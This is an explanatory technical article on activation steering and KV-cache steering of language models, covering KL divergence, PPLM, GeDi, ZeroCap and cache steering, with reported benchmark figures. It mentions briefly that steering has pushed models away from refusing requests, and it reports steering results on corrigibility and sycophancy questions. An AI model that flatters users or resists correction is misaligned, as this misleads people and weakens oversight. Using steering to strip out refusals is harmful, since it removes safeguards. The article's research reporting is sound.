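# Steering a language model during generation while staying close to its original behaviour

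## What is steering, and how is closeness to the original model measured?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It writes by drawing one fragment according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running again. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Steering means changing some of the numbers the model computes between input and output as it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. The text need not change, and the weights stay the same, so removing the addition restores the original model exactly.

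Researchers have steered models towards truthful answers, away from toxic language, and both towards and away from refusing requests. Steering can have side effects because the intermediate numbers carry everything the model has computed about the text. A shift that makes answers more honest can also make them clumsy or cause arithmetic errors. Much of the work on steering is therefore about staying close to the original model, meaning the same model without steering. Researchers measure that closeness in several ways, which do not always agree.

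### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words and word fragments), and the model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the Llama model. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

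A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture as a running sum that every component reads from and adds to. This sum is usually called the residual stream. Adding a vector is a natural way to intervene because a vector added at layer 13 stays in the sum through the final layer, although later layers also respond to it and may amplify or cancel it.

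Attention is the only operation that lets one token affect another. At each layer, fixed matrices convert a token's hidden state into three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. For the current token i, the model multiplies its query with the key of every token j up to and including itself, which gives one score per token:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model uses these weights to average the tokens' values, so the queries and keys determine how much each earlier token's value counts. It then multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Every layer runs many of these attention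 heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The feed-forward part of the layer then processes each token's vector separately.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into the next-token distribution. The program samples a token from this distribution or picks the most likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

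Recomputing the whole text at each generation step would be wasteful, so models normally store earlier results in a key-value cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes this in two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the entire prompt at once and caches every token's key and value at every layer. In the second, decode, it processes only the newest token, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and computes attention against everything in it. The model doesn't keep earlier tokens' queries or hidden states, so those tokens affect later computation only through their keys and values. A change that gets into the cache therefore keeps affecting generation until someone removes it.

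### Where a temporary change can enter

The path just described offers several places to interfere.

| Place of the change | Arithmetic | What it alters directly |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state within the stack | hidden state + αv | Queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs from there upwards |
| Query | query + αv | How the current token's attention spreads over the text |
| Key | key + αv | How much attention that token receives |
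| Value | value + αv | What other tokens take from it when they attend to it |
| Final state, just before the output matrix | final state + αv | The next-token distribution at that step |

The top two rows involve similar arithmetic, but their effects differ more. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) points out that a change to the residual stream disturbs queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs all at once, whereas a change to a query only adds a single known term to each attention score in that head. The effect of a query change is easier to calculate, but it can still do harm because attention may move away from tokens that the answer depends on.

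Methods that add a vector to hidden states normally repeat the addition at every new token, but stored keys and values can be edited just once. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) edits them at one position after the model has processed the prompt, then lets generation run as usual. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a vector to the final hidden state, after the last layer. This cannot change any key or value at that step, so it affects later steps only through the sampled token.

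Prompting also changes hidden states, keys and values, but the model still computes them from real tokens, and the extra tokens take up room in the context. Steering sets these numbers directly, and can set them to something no text would produce. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights and therefore its response to every later input.

Some steering is equivalent to editing a model's weights. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) note in *Inference-Time Intervention* that adding a constant at every token is the same arithmetic as changing the model's bias terms, which are weights, and they released a model with the steering built in that way. In practice, steering differs from weight editing in that the operator can turn it up, down or off between requests or between tokens.

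Steering can also be combined with the other two. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 2 13B Chat on multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, here the model's willingness to let people modify it. On its own, the model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) raised this to 0.79, a steering vector raised it to 0.83, and the two together raised it to 0.93. On sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, adding the vector without a prompt moved the score slightly in the wrong direction, from 0.63 to 0.60.

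### The steering vector

The most common recipe starts from pairs of examples that differ in one respect. Panickssery's team took a question with two possible answers, A and B, and made two copies of it, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the letter of the answer that does not. They ran both through the model, recorded the hidden state at the answer letter in each, and subtracted. Since the question is the same in both copies, most of what the hidden states have in common drops out. Averaging over N pairs removes more of what is peculiar to any one question:

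v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The result is the steering vector. During generation the operator adds a multiple of it to the hidden state at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. Setting α to zero gives the original model, and a negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour. Researchers usually choose the layer, the token positions and the value of α by trying many combinations. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, steering had the strongest effects at and around layer 13.

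The method took shape in 2023. An earlier method, Plug and Play Language Models (2019), used gradients to compute a new change at each step. In June 2023, Li's team computed directions from true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They added these directions to the outputs of a few dozen attention heads, chosen because a simple classifier could best tell true answers from false ones using those outputs. In August, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) showed that a single pair of prompts could be enough. In one example, its method, Activation Addition, subtracts the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the difference near the start of another prompt. With that vector added, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult continued it with a declaration of love. In December, Panickssery's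 team introduced Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses hundreds of pairs because a single pair gave a noisy vector that failed for some behaviours and prompts. It adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

The formula has hardly changed since. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses the same mean difference and addition, and asks how large α can be before other abilities get worse.

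### KL divergence and perplexity

To compare a steered model's next-token distribution with the original's, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions q and p over the same tokens it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

The sum runs over all tokens x, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is the average log-ratio between them, weighted by the first distribution, so swapping the two generally changes the result.

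Take a vocabulary of two tokens. The original model gives them p = (0.5, 0.5) and the steered model gives q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

KL(p‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The gap widens as the change gets larger. If steering pushes the distribution to (0.999, 0.001), KL(steered‖original) is about 0.69 and can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.693), while KL(original‖steered) is 2.76 and has no upper limit. KL(steered‖original) heavily penalises favouring tokens that the original model would hardly ever have produced, whereas KL(original‖steered) heavily penalises nearly ruling out tokens that the original would often have produced.

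KL divergence can legitimately be computed in either order, and papers do not always state which they use. Entesari et al. give a formula for their penalty, KL(steered‖original). Li et al. describe their measure in words, as the divergence between the distributions before and after steering, which could be read either way. A limit of 0.5 nats constrains the model differently depending on the order, so a KL figure means little unless the order is known.

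It also matters whether the figure covers one token or a whole response. Entesari's team show that the divergence between whole responses is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over texts that the steered model itself writes. A modest 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 200 tokens. Many published figures instead come from running both models over the same existing text, as when Li's team used a sample of web pages, and such a figure leaves out whatever happens once the steered model has written itself into an unusual passage. (For small changes there is a convenient approximation, in which KL grows with the square of the change.)

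Perplexity is an older, cruder measure. It is the exponential of the negative average log probability that a model gave to each token of a text. If every token had probability 0.1, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token were picked at random from ten equally likely options. Researchers use perplexity in two ways. They measure the steered model's perplexity on text that people wrote. Turner's team did this with a vector for weddings and found that, relative to the unmodified model, perplexity fell on sentences about weddings and held steady on the rest. Researchers also have a separate model score the steered model's output, as a stand-in for fluency. A low score can mislead here, because text that repeats one sentence for a page is extremely predictable.

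### Three senses of closeness

When a paper describes its steering as minimal or safe, the claim may be about internal values, about output probabilities or about test scores.

Closeness of internal values means that the steered hidden states stay in the region where the model's hidden states normally lie. A rough measure is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. Raj reports this ratio alongside α because the same α can change hidden states slightly in one model and greatly in another. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its model of steering on the plausible assumption that ability declines as hidden states leave their usual region. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that any prompt would produce, because there are only countably many prompts and they reach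 only countably many points in a continuous space. The theorem rules out only exact matches, so a steered state could still lie very near one that a prompt produces.

KL divergence measures how much the steered model's output probabilities differ from the original model's. Another measure of closeness is whether the steered model scores as well as the original on tasks unrelated to the steering, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

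A toy model shows how the first two measures can disagree. Let the final hidden state have two coordinates, a and b, and let the logits of the two tokens be b + a and b − a. At a = b = 0 the distribution is (0.5, 0.5). Adding 100 to b moves the hidden state a long way but raises both logits equally. Softmax ignores a shift that all logits share, so the KL divergence is exactly zero. Adding 1.1 to a instead, a change about ninety times smaller, makes the distribution (0.9, 0.1). Real models also have such directions, at least approximately. Entesari's team stress that steering vectors of equal length can differ greatly in their effect on token probabilities, and that any direction that raises all logits by the same amount leaves those probabilities unchanged. On LLaMA-7B, with the strength set at 20 standard deviations of the heads' usual activity, Li's team measured a KL divergence of 0.02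 nats for a random direction and 0.27 for the truthfulness direction.

Output probabilities and test scores are also only loosely related. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-way question a probability of 0.51 and steering lowers it to 0.49. The divergence is less than a thousandth of a nat, but the model now gets the question wrong. A much larger divergence can leave the score unchanged. Suppose the original model gives answer A 0.6, answer B 0.2 and everything else 0.2, and steering changes these to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. KL(steered‖original) is 0.38 nats, and when writing freely the steered model would mostly start with something other than A or B. A test that only compares A with B would show no change, because A is still twice as likely as B.

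Li's team found something similar. Steering moved LLaMA-7B's next-token distributions by 0.27 to 0.40 nats on average, depending on the set-up, yet its MMLU accuracy rose from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent. They suspect that accuracy rose because MMLU's questions resemble the ones they had used to find the steering directions. If so, the score reflects the similarity between the two sets of questions more than how little the steering disturbed the model.

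Even measures of a model's output can disagree. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) tracks both the KL divergence and the ranking of the outputs that steering should have left alone, because the ranking can change while the divergence stays low. Good results on some benchmarks also don't guarantee good results on others. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on MMLU and two other benchmarks within a fixed limit of one, three or five percentage points, then tested the same settings on tasks not used to choose them, including school mathematics problems. Some of the settings still harmed performance on these tasks.

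## How does gradient steering of the key-value cache work at each step?

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, the first method to steer a language model through its key-value cache. PPLM attached a small scoring model to GPT-2 and used its gradients to adjust the stored keys and values just before each token, so that the text drifted towards a chosen topic or sentiment. It computed a new change for every token, unlike a steering vector, which researchers compute once and reuse on any prompt. PPLM is slow, and methods that need less computation have replaced it. But it included two ways to keep the steered model close to the original, and its tests with human readers show how well they worked.

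The reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. Write p(x) for the probability that the language model gives to a text x, and p(a|x) for the probability that a text x has some attribute a, such as a positive tone. Then the distribution of texts that have the attribute is

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The language model already supplies p(x), the probability of the text, and a very small model can estimate p(a|x), the probability that the text has the desired attribute a. At each token, PPLM takes a few gradient steps on the key-value cache to raise log p(x) and log p(a|x), rather than sampling exactly from the distribution proportional to p(x)p(a|x).

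### One token, step by step

The scoring model can be as simple as a list of words. The list for science has 48, among them "atom", "laws" and "experiment", and the score is the logarithm of their total probability as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log Σ p(w)

For sentiment, the scorer is a one-layer classifier with roughly a thousand trained parameters, and its input is the average of the model's final-layer hidden states. It scores a passage that includes the next token, which has not been chosen yet. Dathathri and colleagues therefore feed the model a blend of all possible tokens' input vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. They can compute a gradient through this blend because it changes smoothly with the cache, whereas a single chosen token would change abruptly.

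Producing one token then goes as follows:

1. The model processes the latest token using the cache H, and the scorer rates the result.
2. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, runs from the score back to the cache. It gives the gradient g, which records for every stored number how fast the score would rise if that number rose slightly.
3. A change to the cache, ΔH, starts at zero and moves a short way along g.
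4. The program repeats steps 1 to 3 with H + ΔH in place of H, for three rounds in all with a word list and ten with the classifier.
5. The model processes the latest token once more with the final H + ΔH, and the program samples the next token.

The update in step 3 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH) with respect to ΔH, and ‖g‖ is its length, computed separately for each layer. The step size α acts as the steering strength. With γ = 1, the setting for sentiment, the division removes the gradient's length and keeps its direction, so every update moves each layer's cache by exactly α.

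Word lists need a different rule. The aim is for a science word to appear somewhere in the passage, but an update of constant size would force one in at every position. For word lists, the method therefore divides the gradient by the largest gradient length seen so far in the passage. This makes the updates smaller at positions where a listed word is unlikely to fit.

The method changes only the cache because earlier tokens affect later ones only through it, so a change there affects everything the model later computes about the past. Dathathri and colleagues describe the result as a gradual reinterpretation of the text so far. When steering with word lists, they altered only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent passages than altering all of them. When steering with a classifier, they updated the whole cache. The change, ΔH, is reset to zero for the next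 token, although in the formulas the altered cache carries over.

Changing the key-value cache affects more than the probability of the listed words. When GPT-2 was steered towards science, it continued "The issue focused on" with a question about the meaning of life that had puzzled philosophers. The first word from the list, "laws", appeared only after that.

### Two ties to the original model

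Gradient updates can raise the score without producing sensible text. Dathathri and colleagues report that unchecked updates quickly led to nonsensical text, so they added two restraints.

One is a KL divergence between the steered and original next-token distributions, which they multiply by 0.01 and build into the gradient. (They describe it in words, which leaves the order of the two distributions open.) The updates therefore climb

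log p(a|x) − 0.01 · KL

This total weights the attribute much more heavily than the divergence. Doubling the attribute's probability adds ln 2, about 0.69, and the divergence would have to grow by 69 nats to cancel that gain. Pushing a two-token distribution from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) increases the divergence by only about half a nat at most. The divergence term also has no effect on the first update, because the two distributions are still identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

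The other restraint acts on the output. After the last update, the program mixes the two distributions by a weighted geometric mean:

final ∝ steered^w · original^(1−w)

The exponent w lies between 0.8 and 0.95. Applying it is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the steered and original logits, so w = 0.9 gives the steered logits nine times the weight of the original ones.

Suppose that the original model gives three tokens the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the steered model gives them (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). With w = 0.9 the three products are

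0.2^0.9 · 0.7^0.1 ≈ 0.227

0.7^0.9 · 0.2^0.1 ≈ 0.618

0.1^0.9 · 0.1^0.1 = 0.100

Dividing the values by their sum, 0.944, gives about (0.24, 0.65, 0.11). Steering lowered the probability of the original model's most likely token by 50 percentage points, and mixing then raised it by four.

The original model's probabilities restrain steering just as weakly on tokens that the original model would practically never produce, where restraint matters most. Suppose steering raises a token's probability from one in a million to 0.5. The original model contributes a factor of (10⁻⁶)^0.1, or about 0.25, so the token's weight before renormalising is 0.5^0.9 · 0.25 ≈ 0.13. That is roughly a quarter of its steered probability, and renormalising can only raise it. The token would therefore appear, on average, at least once in every eight draws. Before renormalising, lowering w, the exponent on the steered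 probability, from 0.9 to 0.8 would leave the token about 7 per cent of its steered probability, and raising it to 0.95 would leave about half.

With restraints this loose, keeping the text readable depended largely on the size and number of the updates. Dathathri and colleagues print several passages that begin "The potato", all steered towards science with different step sizes. At 0.01, the usual value for topics, the passage is about research into the potato's effects on health. At 0.05, it breaks down into the word "experiment" repeated over and over. Neither restraint prevents this, probably because both compare the steered model with what the original would write *given the text so far*. Once a passage has repeated a word several times, the original model also assigns a high probability to more repetition. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens is a cruder remedy, but at a step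 size of 0.03 it made the passages much less repetitive.

### The four-way test

Dathathri and colleagues compared the original 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with the steered version, each with and without reranking, which means generating ten passages, discarding repetitive ones and keeping those the scorer rates highest. Each variant generated 420 passages for topics, from 20 openings and seven word lists, and 90 for sentiment, from 15 openings. Nine paid annotators judged whether the passages matched the target and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Dathathri and colleagues measured perplexity with an older model, the first GPT.

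| Variant | Topic match | Perplexity | Fluency | Sentiment match | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.1% | 39.9 | 3.60 | 19.3% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| Original, reranked | 15.8% | 38.4 | 3.68 | 41.5% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| Steered | 46.9% | 43.6 | 3.39 | 39.6% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| Steered, reranked | 51.7% | 44.0 | 3.52 | 73.7% | 46.6 | 3.29 |

(The paper's running text has the topic figures for the two unsteered variants the wrong way round. These are the ones in its table.)

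The method raised the share of on-topic passages from 11.1 to 46.9 per cent and lowered fluency by about a fifth of a point. Results varied widely by topic. With reranking, 69 per cent of the passages steered towards politics were on topic, compared with only 27 per cent of those steered towards the military.

Steering was less successful for sentiment. It doubled the sentiment match from 19.3 to 39.6 per cent, but annotators' fluency ratings fell from 3.54 to 2.79. Perplexity hardly changed, going from 42.1 to 41.8, so it would not have revealed this loss on its own. Perplexity was also an imprecise measure here, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points between passages within each variant.

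It's not clear why steering for sentiment was so much more damaging than steering for topic. The sentiment runs used a classifier instead of a word list, but they also made ten updates per token instead of three, used three times the step size, and changed the whole cache instead of five tokens' worth. The experiment does not separate the effect of the classifier from the effects of these settings.

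On sentiment, choosing among ten unsteered passages matched the target slightly more often than steering alone (41.5 against 39.6 per cent), with higher fluency (3.65 against 2.79). Choosing one of ten samples, by any rule, can make a given passage at most ten times as likely as before, so KL(reranked‖original) cannot exceed ln 10, about 2.3 nats, for the whole passage. PPLM has no such limit. However, reranking only works if the original model produces what the operator wants reasonably often. The model seldom wrote about the chosen topic unprompted, so reranking alone reached only 15.8 per cent on topic. Combining steering with reranking gave the best sentiment match, 73.7 per cent, and recovered some of the fluency lost to steering.

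PPLM could also steer away from an attribute such as toxicity, by following the negative gradient of a toxicity classifier. GPT-2 wrote toxic text 63.6 per cent of the time when prompted with nonsense strings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output, and steering cut this to 4.6 per cent. On three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, the toxic share fell from 10 to 6 per cent on one and from 12 to 4 per cent on another, but rose from 8 to 10 per cent on the third.

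### ZeroCap: steering by an image

*ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method to make GPT-2, a text-only model, describe images. It scores the text with CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a text fits an image. GPT-2 starts from "Image of a". At each position, the program appends each of the 512 most likely next tokens to the caption so far, and CLIP rates the resulting captions against the image. The program divides these ratings by 0.01 and applies a softmax to get a target distribution. Dividing by 0.01 makes the target very sharp, so a caption rated 0.05 higher gets e⁵, or about 150, times the weight.

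The method then adjusts the cache to lower the sum of two terms:

loss = CE(CLIP's target, steered) + 0.2 · CE(steered, original)

CE is cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of one of the two distributions. The first term pulls the next-token distribution towards words that suit the picture, and the second keeps it near what GPT-2 would have predicted with an unmodified cache. The weight of 0.2 can't be compared directly with PPLM's 0.01, because the two methods' main terms are on different scales. Tewel and colleagues introduced the cut-off at 512 candidates to save time, but it also keeps the output close to the original model, because CLIP never promotes a token that GPT-2 ranks outside its top 512.

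The method then takes five gradient steps, again normalising the gradient's length layer by layer, and restarts the optimisation at the next token. It also keeps several partial captions as candidates. When it kept only one, it described zebras as striped animals, because GPT-2 splits "zebra" into pieces and the method never picked the piece "zeb".

On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human captions, ZeroCap scored 0.87 on CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption fits its image, compared with 0.78 for the best of three systems trained on captioned images. On BLEU-4, which counts phrases shared with the human captions, it scored 2.6 against 41.0. Both comparisons are skewed, because CLIPScore uses the same model that guided ZeroCap's gradients, and BLEU-4 favours systems that learned from captions by the same annotators. ZeroCap's captions used 8,681 different words, compared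 with 2,464 for the most varied of the other three systems.

### The price of a gradient at every token

Each update takes a forward pass and a backward pass, so ten updates take at least twenty passes for a token that would otherwise need one. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) timed PPLM with ten updates per token on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL. It took 3.116 seconds per token, about 52 times as long as the 0.060 seconds the unsteered model took.

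PPLM was too slow for conversation. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied it to DialoGPT, a GPT-2-style model trained on Reddit discussions, and measured 148.5 seconds per token on one graphics card. At that rate, a 20-token reply takes about 50 minutes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.116 seconds, because the hardware and settings differ. ZeroCap took three seconds on one card to generate with five partial captions and 512 candidates, and its running time grows in proportion to both numbers.

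The steered conversation kept most of its quality. Perplexity rose from 39.60 to 45.86, but human judges comparing pairs of replies found no significant difference in how human they seemed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the judges often answered "both". Madotto and colleagues also varied the number of updates and the step size together, and found a threshold beyond which the replies followed the attribute strongly but lost their fluency. The workable range was smaller for negative replies than for positive ones. DialoGPT's makers had filtered toxic material out of its training data, so steering towards negative replies probably moved the model further from what it would normally write.

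To remove the delay, Madotto and colleagues used PPLM to write a set of example replies and trained small extra layers, called adapters, to imitate them. The adapters added less than 1.5 per cent to the model's parameters for each style or topic and cut generation time to 0.123 seconds per token. An independent classifier found the desired attribute in 70.0 per cent of the adapters' replies, against 49.5 per cent for PPLM, and their perplexity was lower, at 41.57. However, the replies were more repetitive, with phrases such as "so so bad". Strictly speaking, this method is a light form of fine-tuning rather than steering, since the gradient computation is done once, before anyone uses the model.

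Krause and colleagues changed the next-token probabilities directly, without using gradients. Dathathri and colleagues had tried a simple version of this and found it weak. Multiplying the probability of every listed word by eleven gave a topic match of 35.7 per cent, against 47.8 per cent for PPLM with reranking in the same comparison. They said this was because such reweighting can't promote related words that aren't on the list.

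GeDi avoids that problem because its scorer rates the whole vocabulary. The scorer is a second, smaller language model that has learned to write in either of two modes, for example positive and negative, depending on a label at the start. For every candidate token, the program compares the probabilities under the two labels and works out by Bayes' rule how likely the text is to belong to the wanted class. It then samples from

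final ∝ original · P(wanted class | text so far, token)^ω

with ω greater than 1, after filtering out some of the tokens that fit the class worst. Two runs of the small model cover every token in the vocabulary, and generation takes 0.095 seconds per token, about 1.6 times the unsteered model's time.

This formula also keeps the output much closer to the original model than PPLM's mixing does. It uses the original probability unchanged, whereas PPLM raises it to a power of at most 0.2. Because the class probability can't exceed one, a token with an original probability of one in a million can't score higher than that before renormalising.

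People rated GeDi's and PPLM's continuations of 50 book openings for tone, from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). Unsteered GPT-2-XL averaged 3.18. Steering towards a positive tone gave 3.65 with GeDi and 3.53 with PPLM, and steering towards a negative tone gave 1.98 with GeDi and 2.62 with PPLM. Readers found the texts about equally book-like, with 4.19 for GeDi and 4.14 for PPLM when the tone was steered to be positive. Each text had two ratings, so only the gap on negative tone looks large enough to be meaningful. Still, GeDi was at least as good as PPLM and more than 30 times as fast.

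The later comparison, on image captions, gave less clear results. *ConZIC* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept CLIP but replaced GPT-2 and its gradients with BERT, a model that fills in missing words. It starts from a caption of blanks and redraws one word at a time, choosing among 200 candidates by how well each fits the sentence and the image. It ran about five times as fast as ZeroCap. On COCO, the version that redraws words in random order had a CLIPScore of 0.99, against 0.87 for ZeroCap, and nearly double the vocabulary. On the five measures that compare captions with human ones, it scored lower than ZeroCap on four, with BLEU-4 falling from 2.6 to 1.3, and higher on the fifth, which uses CLIP to compare meaning (0.83 against 0.79). On a set of sketches, it beat ZeroCap on every measure. Because *ConZIC* also changed the language model, these results don't isolate the effect of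 the gradients.

Since 2023, fixed steering vectors have been the standard choice for most attributes that people want to control, because using one takes a single vector addition per token.

### Gradients during generation in 2026

Gradients have survived in reasoning tasks, where users already accept a good deal of extra computation per answer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, apply them to the logits and leave the cache alone. The model first writes a complete draft answer. The program then treats the draft's logits as adjustable numbers and lowers

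loss = −λ · reward − log p(draft)

where the reward comes from a separate model that predicts whether the answer is correct, and p is the original model's own probability. It samples a new first token from the adjusted logits. If that token differs from the draft's, the model writes another answer from there, and the program keeps the new token only if the new answer earns a higher reward. Then it moves on to the next token.

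The likelihood term keeps the output close to what the original model would write, as PPLM's two restraints do, and for much the same reason. A reward model is reliable on the kind of text the language model normally writes, but optimising beyond that range can produce a bad answer with a high reward. Wang and colleagues also prove that drawing an answer from the original model and refining it along this gradient is equivalent to sampling from a model trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

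They report accuracy gains of over 20 per cent on a hard mathematics benchmark, with 10 to 40 per cent fewer model calls than strong competing methods. Calls are a flattering unit, since the gradient has to pass backwards through both the language model and the reward model. The old expense has not gone away, and the method contains it by skipping tokens that are unlikely to benefit and reusing earlier drafts and caches. (Some work on hidden states now follows a reward too, with a penalty based on Fisher information, a local stand-in for KL divergence.)

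In July 2026, Kuang, Jin and colleagues built directly on PPLM's cache updates in *KV-PRM*. They made a scorer for groups of language-model agents that work on a problem in turn. The scorer reads the existing cache through a single extra token and estimates the chance that the work so far will lead to a correct answer. Because this estimate is differentiable, they could run gradient ascent on the whole cache, which they call KV Steering. They do this only when one agent hands over to the next, so the extra computation is no longer repeated at every token.

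The gains were small. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.8 per cent with Qwen3-4B and from 60.8 to 62.0 per cent with Qwen3-8B. On the AIME contests, it rose by 3.3 points, or one problem in thirty, in three of four cases and did not rise in the fourth. Kuang and colleagues call the technique preliminary. The update has no term to keep the cache close to its original contents, so only the size and number of steps limit how far the cache moves.

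The same scorer improved results more when it was used only to choose between candidate continuations. Picking the best one at each handover, without changing the cache, reached 65.6 per cent on MATH with the smaller model and 67.0 per cent with the larger, though the agents had to write more text to produce the candidates.

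## What happens when the cache is edited once, before generation?

PPLM computed a new change to the cache for every token. Newer methods change the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt and before it generates any text, so generation runs at nearly its normal speed. The researcher has to choose the edit in advance, so it helps to be able to predict its effect. For a single attention head, the attention formula gives that effect exactly.

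### What an edit to a key or a value does

Suppose someone adds the same vector δ to every key that the current token can attend to. Every score then changes by the same amount:

q · (k_j + δ) / √d = s_j + q · δ / √d

Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's attention scores by the same amount. Softmax gives the same weights after such a shift, so the addition has no effect. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved this for the learned vector that some models add to every key, and concluded that designers could leave it out. A one-time edit to the cache differs slightly because tokens generated afterward have keys without the added vector. The shift then applies only to the prompt, which gains or loses attention relative to the new text.

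Most current models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains that the cache usually holds keys that are already rotated, and that values are usually not rotated. Adding the same vector to every rotated key still cancels out, but adding it before rotation does not, because each position rotates it by a different angle. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) shows that the gap between the scores of two tokens at positions a and b then changes in proportion to q · (R_a − R_b)δ, where q is the query, δ is the added vector, and R_a and R_b are the rotations at the two positions. If the two rotations differ by half a turn, the added vector raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount.

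Values behave differently. The attention weights w_j sum to one, so adding δ to every value gives

Σ w_j (v_j + δ) = Σ w_j v_j + δ

Adding δ to every value vector a head attends to shifts the head's output by exactly δ, whatever the query. If only one token's value changes, the shift is δ multiplied by that token's attention weight.

Editing a single key redistributes attention. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an edit raises the third token's score by 1. Its weight before normalising grows by a factor of e, from 0.2 to 0.544. Dividing by the new total of 1.344 gives weights of about 0.372, 0.223 and 0.405, so the third token gets about twice as much attention as before and the other two each lose about a quarter of theirs. Adding δ to the third token's value instead would leave the weights unchanged and shift the output by 0.2δ.

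Editing a key only changes how the attention head averages the values already in the cache, so the head's output stays within their range. But the effect depends on the query, and a query pointing opposite to the edit would give the edited token less attention. Editing a value can push the output outside that range, but always in a direction known beforehand.

### Cache steering

Belitsky and colleagues used such an edit to make small models reason step by step before answering. Their method, cache steering, works as follows:

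1. They build pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same solved examples and end with the same question, but only one includes the reasoning behind each example's answer, which GPT-4o wrote.
2. They run both prompts through the model, record the last token's key and value at every layer, and subtract. Averaging over 100 to 400 pairs gives a key vector S_k and a value vector S_v for each layer.
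3. They add a neutral token, such as a newline, to the end of a new prompt. Without it, the model would predict the first token of its answer while still processing the token they want to edit, and the edit would come too late for that prediction.
4. Once the model has read the prompt, they edit the token before the neutral one at every layer, replacing its key k with k + c_k S_k and its value v with v + c_v S_v.
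5. The model generates its answer as usual.

The method can edit both keys and values, but the best settings had c_k = 0 (no key edit) in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The main results therefore come almost entirely from editing values. Token position may explain why. The prompt with reasoning is longer, so its last token has a later position than the other prompt's, and the difference between their rotated keys reflects position as well as reasoning.

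For Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Benchmark | Original | Prompt: "Let's think step by step" | Hidden-state steering at every token | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.3 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.9 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 80.0 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 82.9 |

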